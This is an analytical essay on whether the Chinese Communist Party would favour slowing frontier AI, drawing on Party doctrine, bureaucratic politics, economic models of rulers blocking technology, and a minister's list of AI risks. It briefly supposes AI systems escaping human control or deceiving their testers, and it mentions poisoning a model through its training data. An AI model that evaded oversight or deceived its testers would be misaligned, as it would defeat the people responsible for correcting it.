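# Would the Chinese Communist Party's concern for its own rule lead it to favour slowing frontier AI?

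## What would it mean for the Party to want slower AI?

The Chinese Communist Party (the Party) directs China's state, army and courts, and its doctrine puts the security of its own rule ahead of every other kind of security. It also censors what AI systems say. Some observers infer that the Party could welcome a slowdown of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Others expect economic growth, rivalry with the United States and the usefulness of AI for policing to lead it to oppose one.

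In September 2026 Chinese officials made statements that each camp could cite. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that hostile use of AI could threaten China's political security, according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). When a reporter asked the next day about calls by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk to slow frontier AI work, the foreign ministry's spokesman replied that spreading threat narratives served nobody's interests, according to Wu and Cao's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua.

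Whether those two statements conflict depends on what "slower AI" means. A government can slow release by delaying or restricting public use of existing models, or slow training by limiting how fast developers build more capable ones. It could, for instance, cap the computing power used to train a single model. China could limit training on its own, or China and the United States could both commit to binding limits (a joint slowdown).

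China clearly slows the release of AI models. Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that most new public-facing models must go through registration and a battery of tests before launch. Chan also finds that Chinese developers are trying to move faster to narrow the gap with American models. They can do so under these rules because delaying a model's release need not delay work on the next one. If a laboratory finishes a model in January and the regulator holds it back until June, the public gets it five months late, but the laboratory can start training its successor in February.

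The content of the tests matters too. Sacks, in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, a newspaper column published in Arabic, describes the main purpose of official scrutiny as checking that models comply with Chinese censorship. Chinese law does not require developers to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which relays reporting by the New York Times. So a model could presumably become much more capable without getting much harder to approve, as long as it gave acceptable answers about Taiwan and Tiananmen Square. (There is an indirect link, since a firm that cannot launch a product earns less money to train the next one. That would be a side effect of censorship, though, and hardly evidence that anyone in Beijing wants slower training.)

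Evidence that the Party wanted to slow training would be a measure such as a cap on computing power, a licence for large training runs, or an order to stop one. The closest measure so far is a draft of export controls, which the commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October 2026. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* sets out the draft, which covers any model that has at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, or ranks in the top ten of a leaderboard. A cap on training would need this kind of definition of the frontier. But the draft requires a licence only for sending such a model abroad, so a company could go on training models of any size at home.

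Slow progress also does not show that the Party wants slower progress. Chan mentions that Chinese developers are progressing more slowly and that they have limited access to computing power. He does not say that one causes the other, but a laboratory short of chips would train models slowly whatever its government wanted.

A government could refuse to limit only its own developers but accept limits that bound both countries, because the main drawback of stopping alone is that the rival continues. It could also refuse a joint slowdown because it is behind and a freeze would preserve the other side's lead. The September dismissal does not settle which position Beijing holds. Bloomberg summarised Amodei's proposal as coordination between companies, the United States and other democracies, whereas Chan took him to want the whole world to slow down. CNA reported in *How China is preparing for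 the risk of AI escaping human control* that the state newspaper China Daily likened the plan to a club with membership rules drafted before anyone had seen the guest list. An official who objects to those terms might still accept a joint slowdown on different ones.

### What the Party means by security

The official term for the safety of Party rule is "political security". It is part of the "overall national security outlook", a doctrine that Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, put forward on 15 April 2014 at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, which he chairs. The outlook is called "overall" because it covers politics, the economy, defence and newer risks such as those from data and AI. Ten years later, Chen's *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook* divided political security into the security of state power, the political system and ideology,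 and called it the lifeline of national security.

Chen's account of the same doctrine includes scientific and technological self-reliance as a strategic support for national security. Falling behind in AI is therefore also a security problem, so something politically risky does not always have to give way. An official can cite the doctrine to argue for censoring a chatbot or for building a better one.

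The Party handles this tension with a formula, "coordinating development and security". The Central Committee included it in the guiding principles for the five-year plans that began in 2021 and 2026. Chen (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of it, in an April essay for *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. Xi describes development and security as two wings of one body and two wheels of one drive, meaning that neither lasts without the other. Chen calls development the "primary task" and national security the "number one priority", which puts both first, and asks officials to pursue development without pause and security without letting up. He also says that technological competition between the great powers has reached the stage of "close-quarters combat", and cites the use of AI in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran as a sign of future warfare.

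A formula that contains no ranking is compatible with many policies. Chen's September essay is a little more definite about AI. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen describes innovation as the primary driving force and security as the baseline requirement. On this reading, officials push development as far as it will go, provided that security stays above a minimum level. The Party would then have a reason to slow training only if it came to believe that more capable models would themselves push security below that minimum, and that no other measure would prevent this.

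Chen does propose other measures. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks so that the technology develops in a healthy and orderly way. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), an essay for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Lee lists Chen's remedies as stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better monitoring of risks, and more domestic technological capacity. The last remedy points towards faster development.

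The vocabulary also causes trouble, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Lee points out that it blurs the line between the risks of frontier models, public safety and the security of the regime. An English reader who meets "AI safety" in a translated Chinese document may think of a model that resists shutdown when the drafters meant forbidden content. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and assume a phrase is about content when it is not. In 2024 a Party plenum called for what the English versions render as an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". A specialist who spoke to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, took the phrase to concern public safety rather than content, because it appeared in a section on public security and public safety. The group's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese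 and Western ideas of safe AI still differ fundamentally. Xi's insistence that AI stay under "human control" is similarly ambiguous, and Lee asks whose control he means.

### Who decides, and what each body wants

The top leadership around Xi has final authority. Several bodies below it make AI policy, and Lee divides them into those that care most about control and those that care most about speed, though Lee acknowledges the division is imperfect.

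The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the Ministry of State Security (MSS) are both on the side of control. The CAC, the Party-run regulator of online content and AI services, oversees content rules, algorithm filings, security assessments and the labelling of synthetic media. The MSS, Chen's ministry, conducts espionage abroad and political security work at home. Both want to know how AI affects the flow of information and to be able to intervene.

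The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) favour speed. Both are central to carrying out "AI Plus", a 2025 State Council programme to spread AI through industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. Its targets include adoption rates for AI agents and new intelligent devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Local officials also push for speed, since they gain by building computing centres and showing that people use AI.

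A smaller community worries about frontier risk as Western researchers understand it. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), which jointly issued trial rules for the ethical review of research, partly belongs to this community. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, also part of it, has defined "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. Lee judges that the community has far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

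The community's most visible organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association, bears that out. It began work in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main function was to represent China in international discussions and advise the government, and that it did not appear to have the structure to test frontier models itself. Some of its members, including the Shanghai laboratory, do evaluate models (AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*). Because the association is a coalition, the government could raise the standing of several institutions at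 once without choosing between them.

Independent safety work in China also has almost no funding, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*. This is in part because Chinese law places charities under Party leadership and the authorities prefer donations to go to services such as schools and poverty relief. That leaves the state to lead on safety, so researchers who might argue for slower training depend on the government they would have to persuade.

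The army does not seem likely to support slowing AI. Lee finds little sign of support for restraint in its published doctrine, which made "intelligentization", roughly building AI into warfare, a formal objective in 2019.

The division between control and speed is real, but it does not neatly match the boundaries between agencies. MIIT co-issued the rules on labelling AI-generated content. The CAC supervises TC260, the committee that writes China's AI safety standards, and its latest framework covers loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts outside effective human direction. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued a policy on AI agents, which names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour. Chen, who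 comes from the core of the security apparatus, wants the country to treat AI as a strategic industry.

### Control and speed

Lee uses this map to contrast China with the United States. Americans worry about the model itself and argue about safety and speed: how fast capabilities should advance compared with the ability to evaluate and secure them, and how much evidence a developer should need before deployment. The dominant Chinese argument is about control and speed, and the worry is that the spread of AI will weaken the Party's command over information, data and social order.

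If Lee is right, the Party's fears are a much weaker reason to expect it to favour a slowdown. A government that fears the model itself has an obvious reason to want the next one later, but one that fears what people will do with the model can demand registration, labels, monitoring and the power to switch a service off, none of which requires slower training.

However, "speed" in Chinese industrial policy means, to an unusual degree, speed of adoption. Chan likewise describes policymakers as focused on resilient supply chains and on spreading AI through the economy. A limit on frontier training would not directly stop factories, hospitals and city governments from adopting existing models, so in principle the Party could hold back the frontier and keep most of AI Plus. That supports the inference, but rivalry is a bigger obstacle than the adoption targets. Chen himself warned in September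 that countries with an advantage in AI might use it to impose technology controls and monopolise industry standards.

The contrast can also be overstated. Sacks objects that viewing China only through state security misses the range of opinion inside the country. The specialist who spoke to the China Media Project in 2024 thought that leaders had already come to see AI governance as a question of national power, rather than mainly a matter of public opinion that they could leave to the CAC. That shift would make leaders more receptive to concerns about loss of control. It would also make falling behind a more serious concern, which may be why Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, described Beijing's safety concerns as rising but still bound up with geopolitical competition. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of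 It* similarly describes Beijing in 2026 as taking the risks seriously but rejecting the premise that China's own progress is the problem.

### Reading motives from public documents

Outsiders do not see the minutes of the Politburo or the Central National Security Commission, so they infer what the leadership wants from rules, speeches and conduct, which deserve different weights. A binding rule costs companies money and commits officials to enforcing it. A speech commits the government to less, and the speaker is representing an office. The head of the Ministry of State Security would be expected to dwell on hostile forces, and a foreign ministry spokesman to address foreigners. Stock phrases deserve the least weight. Any official who writes about AI has to mention "coordinating development and security", so the phrase reveals little about what that official would do if the two conflicted.

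Silence about a slowdown is also hard to interpret. Bloomberg noted that Chen's September essay did not mention the American calls to slow down. But the essay appeared on a Sunday, the day after Amodei published his proposal, so Chen had very probably finished writing it before those calls were made.

Some basic facts about Chinese institutions remain unclear. Singer and colleagues found it credible that China's safety association has government support, but could not establish the exact relationship. Only five of China's ten leading AI firms reported results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026, according to a count that NDTV attributes to the consultancy Concordia AI. With so little information, foreign observers reach opposite conclusions. ChinaTalk describes one camp that thinks China is inherently unconcerned about AI risk, and another that declares once or twice a year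 that China has started to take the risk seriously, whenever Xi or another senior figure gives a speech about it.

Conduct is the best guide of the three, but the Party can hide that as well. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology research at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on releasing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Judging by the COVID-19 pandemic, she expects the authorities would keep what had happened secret.

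## Why might a ruling party hold back a useful technology?

Western technologists have made the best-known arguments that the Party would slow AI out of self-interest. Some think its leaders will fear that an AI system could replace the Party. Others think the leaders will fear AI's effect on public order, whichever country builds it.

### A superintelligence in charge of China

Max Tegmark is an AI scientist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 asking laboratories to pause work on advanced AI. In November 2024 he told CNBC that China has little incentive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that can outsmart humans (*China's AI balancing act*, CNBC, reposted by Newsio). According to Tegmark, Elon Musk said he had told senior Chinese officials in early 2023 that if someone built AGI, the superintelligence, not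 the Communist Party, would control China. Tegmark said that some of the officials had never thought about this and reacted strongly, and that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

Tegmark concluded that the Chinese government would have a reason not to build AGI even if the United States did not exist, because it wants to stay in control and he believes nobody can control such a system. At a conference in Lisbon, he said that whoever gets AGI first will lose control to a "future machine species", according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024). If he is right, the winner of the race gains nothing, and rivalry is no reason to hurry. He therefore expects the United States and China each to impose safety standards on their own companies for their own protection. He thinks both would then want to stop North Korea or anyone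 else from building AGI, and would push the rest of the world into a moratorium.

An official who thought that Chinese engineers could control AGI would have no reason to slow it down for fear of losing control. Even an official who had that fear might race anyway. The South China Morning Post column *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* recalled a chatbot that a Chinese platform withdrew after it described the Chinese dream as living in America, and warned against trying to withdraw a superintelligent system the same way. But the column concluded that Beijing had to compete because the Americans and others were already in the race.

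The story about Musk is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think. Tegmark was describing someone else's meeting, and CNBC got no immediate comment from China's foreign ministry. Musk did give a similar account in public. Chowdhury, in *Elon Musk says he told China's leaders*, reports that he described talks with senior leaders in connection with a trip to China in May, and said of his warning, "I think that did resonate." But the officials were receiving a major foreign investor and would probably have listened politely to most things he said.

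The dates do not fit the claim that the warning led to regulation. *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline by the German China-research institute MERICS, dates the draft rules on generative AI to April 2023 and the final rules to July. If Musk gave his warning in May, the draft already existed. China had also regulated AI earlier, requiring technology companies to give the government details of their algorithms from 2022, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). MERICS describes the draft as an extension of earlier rules on synthetic content, which suggests that the regulator was worried about what chatbots would say.

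Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, was on the call in which Musk described his trip. He agreed with Musk that the Party wants control, but he thought advanced AI would strengthen that control, whereas Musk thought AI would weaken it. Tangermann's *Elon Musk Warns Chinese Leaders That AI Could Take Over the Country* quotes Gallagher as replying that Chinese leaders would use AI as an "instrument for total tech totalitarian control".

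### American AI as a threat to Chinese stability

A different argument does not require anyone in Beijing to believe in superintelligence. It appears in the comments under *My assessment of the Chinese AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The post dismissed a Chinese AI guideline as public relations and said the people who saw it as a sign of interest in an "AI disarmament treaty" did not understand China.

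One commenter replied that China would not need to be idealistic to agree to a treaty. China's regulations suggest that Beijing sees near-term AI as a threat to stability. An American model could threaten stability in China as much as a Chinese one could, so Beijing would presumably like the United States to limit new large models. The commenter thought Beijing would plausibly accept enthusiastically if Washington offered to block the training of big new systems on condition that China did the same.

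This argument is better than Musk's because it explains why the Party might want a joint slowdown while refusing to slow down alone, and because it starts from a fear that officials express. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* reports that Chen Yixin's September essay named two American models as sources of new cyber risks. Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that the essay did not mention human extinction.

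The inference from regulation to slower training is weak, because rules that delay a model's release don't necessarily slow work on the next one. The release delay in 2023 was also short. According to MERICS, the regulator approved Baidu's ERNIE Bot and ten other models for release in August, a month after it issued the final rules.

Another participant in the discussion, who wrote of China as "we", objected that China wanted to lead by years, so stopping at a tie would amount to losing. The same participant doubted that language models could destabilise China in the near term, because people have to submit real identification before they can post on Chinese websites. If this is right, the Party already has an easy defence against some of the foreign propaganda that might otherwise make a treaty attractive.

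The commenter's prediction was about how Beijing would answer an American offer to limit training on both sides. Events up to late 2026 have not properly tested it, because President Trump made no such offer and wrote before the September summit in Washington that he wanted to leave AI where it was. Beijing did dismiss the American calls for a slowdown, and Lee records that neither government agreed to slow anything at the summit.

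Forum members later argued over whether the belief that the Party was "scared of AI" had been wrong. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* cited the strength of Chinese open-weight models. A defender of the belief replied that the Party still valued stability and control, and asked whether China would really prefer a race to a pause. The two sides were partly addressing different questions. China's progress refutes the claim that it would never compete, but a country can build good models while its rival does and still prefer that both stop.

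### The same prediction about the internet

In the CNBC article that Newsio reposted, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China said she would not count on China to limit its own AI capabilities out of fear for Party rule, because similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. She expected China to try to dominate AGI while building technical and regulatory limits on what AGI may do inside the country.

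The internet is a strong comparison because the Party kept its commercial benefits and censored the rest. It also shows that a technology can be politically dangerous when left uncontrolled even if the Party has no reason to give it up.

However, Schaefer's objection is much stronger against the fear of subversive chatbots than against the fear of a superintelligence. A website does not try to evade a censor by itself, although its users may. If a future AI system could deceive its testers or act outside their direction, Chinese regulators might be unable to repeat what they did with the internet.

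Schaefer's objection was about China limiting itself alone, so it leaves open a joint slowdown. In the same article she said that nations would ideally regulate themselves together once the dangers of competition exceeded the rewards, and that some Chinese policymakers had called for an international body under the United Nations, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### The political replacement effect

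*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) offers a theory of why rulers sometimes refuse technology that would make their countries richer. Several European governments obstructed industry in the nineteenth century, even though a ruler who is sure of keeping power should welcome any innovation that raises output, because there will be more to tax.

Their explanation is the political replacement effect, in which rulers block innovation when they expect it to make them easier to displace. The innovation might enrich a rival group, as factories enriched the urban middle class. It might also cause unrest in places where the ruler has not stationed troops, or change the conditions in which the ruler first won power.

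In this theory, rulers block a technology because they fear losing power rather than income. British landowners accepted industrialisation, although it lowered the value of their land, because they expected to go on governing. The rest of society cannot buy off a ruler who expects to be overthrown, because whoever takes power next could stop the payments.

Acemoglu and Robinson model this mathematically. A ruler chooses whether to adopt an innovation that multiplies national output by α, a number greater than 1. Citizens then learn how much they would lose by replacing the ruler, and replace him if they would be better off overall. Any new ruler adopts the innovation, which gives citizens a reason to remove a ruler who refused it.

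The cost of replacing the ruler is partly random. Measured against output, it averages μ if the ruler has adopted the innovation and γμ if the ruler has refused. Here μ is the ruler's incumbency advantage, and γ, which is at least 1, measures how much of that advantage the innovation would destroy. The chance of staying in power is ½ + μ after adopting and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) after refusing, within the limits of 0 and 1. The ruler adopts if

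α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

The left side is the ruler's chance of staying in power after adopting the innovation, multiplied by the larger output the ruler can then tax. The right side is the ruler's chance of staying in power after refusing it. Suppose, for illustration, that the innovation raises output by a tenth (α = 1.1) and that refusing it makes the ruler three times as hard to remove (γ = 3).

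| Incumbency advantage (μ) | Survival after adopting | Survival after refusing | Value of adopting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strong competition) | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopt |
| 0.2 (some security) | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 | Refuse |
| 0.5 (secure) | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopt |

A ruler who faces strong competition adopts the innovation because citizens would probably remove a ruler who refused it. A secure ruler adopts it because nobody can take advantage of the disruption. A ruler between these two has a good hold on power, but refuses the innovation because it could destroy that hold. With these values, the ruler does better by refusing when μ is between about 0.08 and 0.41.

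Rulers are less likely to block a technology when they face a foreign threat, but they may still do so. In an extension of the model, another country may invade, and is more likely to succeed if the ruler's economy is backward. With the same invented values, if invasion is a real danger whatever the ruler does, the range in which the ruler gains by blocking shrinks to between about 0.11 and 0.33. Acemoglu and Robinson also find that rulers are more likely to block innovation when holding office brings them large rents, such as income from land, and less likely when the workforce is well educated.

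### Railways in Russia and Austria-Hungary

Russia is one of their two main examples of blocking. They say it built only one railway line under Nicholas I, who reigned from 1825 to 1855. Historians they cite say the state feared that industry would concentrate revolutionary workers in the cities, that railways would let them travel, and that education would create opposition to the monarchy.

Defeat in the Crimean War changed official policy. Alexander II, the next tsar, saw that inferior technology left Russia exposed to foreign powers, and he began building railways on a large scale. The old fears also turned out to be reasonable, since industrialisation brought unrest to the cities and a revolution followed in 1905.

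The Habsburg emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". The first line was built only after he died in 1835, and the government didn't begin to promote industry vigorously until after the revolution of 1848. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast both empires with Britain, and with Germany after about 1850, where landed elites were secure enough to let industry grow.

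These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they do not show how often it operates. Acemoglu and Robinson call their own historical interpretations "necessarily speculative" and say that firmer conclusions would need statistical tests. The estimates of industrial output per person that they reproduce fit their account only loosely. On a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100, Germany rose from 15 in 1860 to 85 in 1913, while Russia rose from 8 to 20. But Japan, which they present as a successful response to a foreign threat, rose from 7 to 20, the same final level as Russia.

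Acemoglu and Robinson shared the 2024 Nobel economics prize with Simon Johnson for research on how political institutions shape prosperity (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024). That subject is much broader than their claim about rulers blocking technology, so the prize does not settle whether that claim is right. Arslanov (2016) finds a systematic bias in how Acemoglu and Robinson interpret historical cases. The criticism concerns their later work on "inclusive" institutions, but it is a reason for caution about the cases they use to support the blocking claim too.

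### How far does the theory apply to AI?

The first difficulty is deciding how secure the Party is. If it is well entrenched, the theory predicts that it will adopt AI with little fear. If its leaders feel less secure than they look, they may be in the middle range where blocking the technology benefits them. The Party's preoccupation with political security could support either view, because it may be a sign of anxiety or may have made the Party secure.

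The effect of foreign threats is easier to see in China. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a cycle in which Beijing tightened control of technology companies when it felt confident and relaxed it when it felt behind. This pattern fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, and suggests that the Party would be least willing to slow AI when it thought the United States was pulling ahead. However, the cycle concerned regulation in general, not limits on training.

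The Party also has much closer ties to AI than the landowners who opposed railways had to industry. Russian aristocrats drew their income from land and serfs, and industry would mainly have benefited other people. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places Chinese AI policy in a long history of treating science as a main engine of development and state-building. A leadership that bases part of its claim to rule on technological progress would weaken that claim by obstructing it.

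Japan after 1868 is probably a closer parallel than Russia. Its leaders industrialised because they feared the Western powers, and at the same time strengthened central government by stripping the great lords of their power. They left much of industry to a few wealthy families in close contact with the state. China could likewise promote AI while keeping the companies that build it under political supervision.

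The model also assumes that γ is at least 1, which means innovation can never make the ruler harder to remove. That may be reasonable for railways, but it fits AI poorly because AI can help a government watch and police its population. The size of the economic gain matters too. If the innovation in the invented example raised output by half instead of a tenth, the ruler would adopt it at every level of security. People who expect the largest economic gains from AI should therefore be slower to assume that rulers will refuse it, unless they also expect it to be far more disruptive.

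Musk's warning falls outside the model, where the threat is that other people will replace the ruler, which a secure ruler can prevent. A superintelligence that escaped control would not need to win over citizens or organise a revolt, so a strong police force might offer little protection. A secure government could therefore have a reason to block AI that it never had for blocking railways.

The effects of AI are also harder to keep out of a country than those of railways were. Francis I could keep railways out of Austria by refusing permission to build them, because a railway in England could not carry revolutionaries into Vienna. The Party cannot keep out every effect of American AI this way, because a model trained in California can help someone attack a Chinese network. Holding back Chinese AI would leave that danger in place and might make it harder to defend against.

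Acemoglu and Robinson's theory helps explain why a ruler might fear an innovation, but not why a ruler would agree to a joint slowdown. They consider a single ruler deciding whether to adopt a technology, not two rivals who could both hold back. The technologies they discuss also already existed elsewhere, so refusing to build a railway is more like restricting the use of an existing AI model than delaying the invention of the next one.

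### Four conditions for a joint slowdown

The Party's concern for its rule would lead it to favour a joint slowdown only if its leaders believed four things.

1. **Frontier AI endangers Party rule.** The danger could come from a system that escapes control, or from people who use AI against the Party. Without some such danger, the replacement effect does not arise.
2. **Cheaper controls cannot remove the danger.** If censorship, licensing, identity checks or blocks on foreign services are enough, the Party can do what it did with the internet and keep the technology.
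3. **AI's help to growth and rule is worth less than the danger.** More exactly, the part of that help which China would give up by slowing down must be worth less than the danger it would avoid.
4. **The slowdown binds the United States too.** Otherwise China gives up its own progress and still faces American systems. Chinese leaders would also have to believe that the United States was keeping to the agreement.

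These conditions apply only to the argument from Party rule. China might want a joint slowdown for other reasons, for example to gain time for its chip industry or because scientists had persuaded its leaders that AI threatened everyone. The Party could also meet the first condition for years without favouring any slowdown. An official's public worries about AI and political stability provide evidence about the first condition but hardly any about the other three.

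### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that Party leaders care only about the risk of losing power over the next ten years, and can measure it in percentage points. The numbers below are all invented to show how the conditions interact. The column for lost benefits covers economic growth and help with policing, converted into added risk to Party rule.

| Policy | Own AI systems | Foreign AI systems | Falling behind | Lost benefits | Total |
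|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Joint slowdown | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| China slows alone | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 13 |

The joint slowdown is the best of the three policies, by one point. Slowing alone is by far the worst, because China gives up the same benefits as in a joint slowdown but still faces the same foreign systems and falls further behind. A government with these estimates would reject a request to slow down alone but might accept a binding agreement.

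The agreement is worth having only if the United States is likely to keep it. Suppose American cheating would leave China as badly off as slowing alone would. If the chance of cheating is *p*, China's expected loss under the agreement is 7 × (1 − *p*) + 13 × *p*, or 7 + 6*p*. That is less than the 8 points for racing only if *p* is below one in six.

Inspections could make Beijing more willing to take the risk. If they exposed American cheating early enough for China to limit its losses to 10 points, Beijing could accept any chance of cheating below one in three. But China would also be tempted to cheat. If it raced in secret while the United States slowed down, it might face 3 points of risk from its own systems, 1 from foreign systems and nothing from falling behind or lost benefits. That total of 4 is well below 7, so Washington would also have reason to want inspections.

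Tegmark's claim that China would hold back even without an American rival requires a much greater fear of AI than these numbers reflect. With no foreign systems and nobody to fall behind, racing would mean a loss of 3 points and slowing down a loss of 4. The risk from China's own systems would have to exceed 4 points for slowing down to be the better choice. If the United States were still racing, that risk would have to exceed 8 points.

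Domestic controls can also reverse the result. If they cut the risk from China's own systems from 3 points to 1 without slowing training, the total risk from racing falls from 8 to 6, and racing beats the joint slowdown even if the Americans are certain to keep their word. Any measure that brought that risk below 2 points would be enough. Better defences against foreign AI would have the same effect if they removed more than a point of risk from racing and did little to reduce the risk under a joint slowdown, in which foreign systems are already less dangerous.

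## Which threats to its rule does the Party see in AI?

Chen Yixin's essay of 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine, is among the most detailed public accounts of the dangers that Chinese leaders see in AI. Its title translates roughly as "Build a comprehensive security barrier for AI and promote its healthy, orderly development". Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reproduces the opening, in which Chen calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and quotes Xi's instruction to keep a firm hold on the initiative in developing and governing it.

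Chen had published similar warnings in the magazine before. *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* (Liu) reports that in 2023 he wrote about AI-driven "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to shape what a population believes and how it reacts, and called online rumour the most prevalent hazard. In September 2025 he described foreign suppression of China's cyber technology industry as the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity, according to *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025). Both concerns are among the six risks he listed in 2026.

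### The six risks

Chen puts political security first in his list of AI's risks. More than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, he writes, and the country's models were processing over 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) every day. In the list, which was republished in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), he says that "hostile forces" and people with bad intentions use deepfake recordings, AI-written text, AI-made images and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. He says the rumours stir up antagonism, and he regards the result as a war over public opinion that directly threatens the Party's political system and ideology.

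He gives no example, so suppose someone forges a recording in which a mayor orders hospitals to hide deaths after a factory fire. Forgers once needed an actor or some editing skill, and censors could search for copies of one file. With generative AI, the forger can make a hundred versions, and automated accounts can post them alongside invented eyewitness stories. Residents may conclude that many of their neighbours already believe the story and are angry. If some of them then go to city hall to demand an answer, the rumour becomes a public-order problem.

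This danger depends on cheap, plentiful forgery, which existing models can already supply, though a more capable model might make the recording more convincing. Xi also seems less worried about this danger than Chen does. He spoke to the Politburo about the internet in November 2025, and Xinhua summarised his remarks in *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party*. In the introduction to its translation of that summary, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology judged that Xi appeared to view AI more as a help to the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it.

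Chen's second risk, cyberattack, depends much more on how capable the models are. He cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that hacking has entered a new stage, in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale and AI systems fight each other. According to Chen, some countries and organisations can already find flaws in bulk, link them automatically into a route through a network, and complete complex hacking tasks. Attackers therefore need less skill and money, which puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. In 2023 he had listed transport, energy, finance and communications as sectors where the effects could be dire.

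The third risk is leaks and espionage. Chen writes that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to trawl the internet, mine data and build profiles of people. He also blames Chinese users, some of whom send sensitive material abroad by pasting it into foreign AI products. Others installed open-source AI agents that outsiders could exploit to take control of a user's device. One of these agents, nicknamed "Lobster", became very popular in early 2026.

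His ministry had warned the public about a related habit in June, in a post titled *'AI Transfer Stations'* (2026). The "stations" are resellers that offer bulk access to Chinese and foreign models. Some operate without a licence and have weak security, and the ministry said they sometimes leaked or resold their customers' data.

Fourth, Chen complains of technological monopoly. He accuses "relevant countries", clearly meaning the United States, of using their lead in AI theory, model design and computing power to keep others behind. He says their methods include trade blacklists, export controls, control of industry standards and closed-source products. In this case the danger to China is having too little advanced AI.

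The fifth risk, disruption of social governance, is the only one in which Chen treats the technology itself as the main problem. Algorithms may amplify existing prejudices, and nobody can see how they reach their decisions. Attackers can "poison" a model by slipping malicious data into its training data. When an automated system makes a bad decision, it is hard to say who is responsible. Chen adds that laws, ethical principles and regulators keep falling behind AI's rapid development.

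The sixth threat is warfare. Chen writes that whichever side uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative. He again cites the war with Iran, in which he says AI moved from a supporting role to a key one by merging intelligence, identifying targets and helping commanders decide. This is a warning about foreign armies, but it is also an argument for giving China's own army better AI.

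None of the six is an AI system that escapes human direction, although other Chinese documents do cover that risk.

### Other people's AI

Chen does not discuss how a slowdown would affect any of these risks, so the last two columns below are inferences from his descriptions of them.

| Risk | Main source | If China slowed its own training | If the United States slowed training |
|---|---|---|---|
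| Political rumour | Hostile users, at home or abroad | Little effect | Little effect |
| Cyberattack | Foreign states and groups | Weaker Chinese defences | Less danger |
| Leaks and espionage | Foreign spies and careless Chinese users | More temptation to use foreign products | Slightly less danger |
| Technological monopoly | Foreign governments and companies | A wider gap | A narrower gap, if China continued |
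| Social governance | The technology and the Chinese organisations that use it | More time to write rules | Little effect |
| Warfare | Foreign armed forces | A weaker Chinese army | Less danger |

Most of Chen's list concerns what other people do with AI, and the only models he names as dangerous are American. If his list is a fair guide to what the leadership fears, it gives China one modest reason to slow its own training, to let the law catch up, and at least three good reasons to want the United States to slow down.

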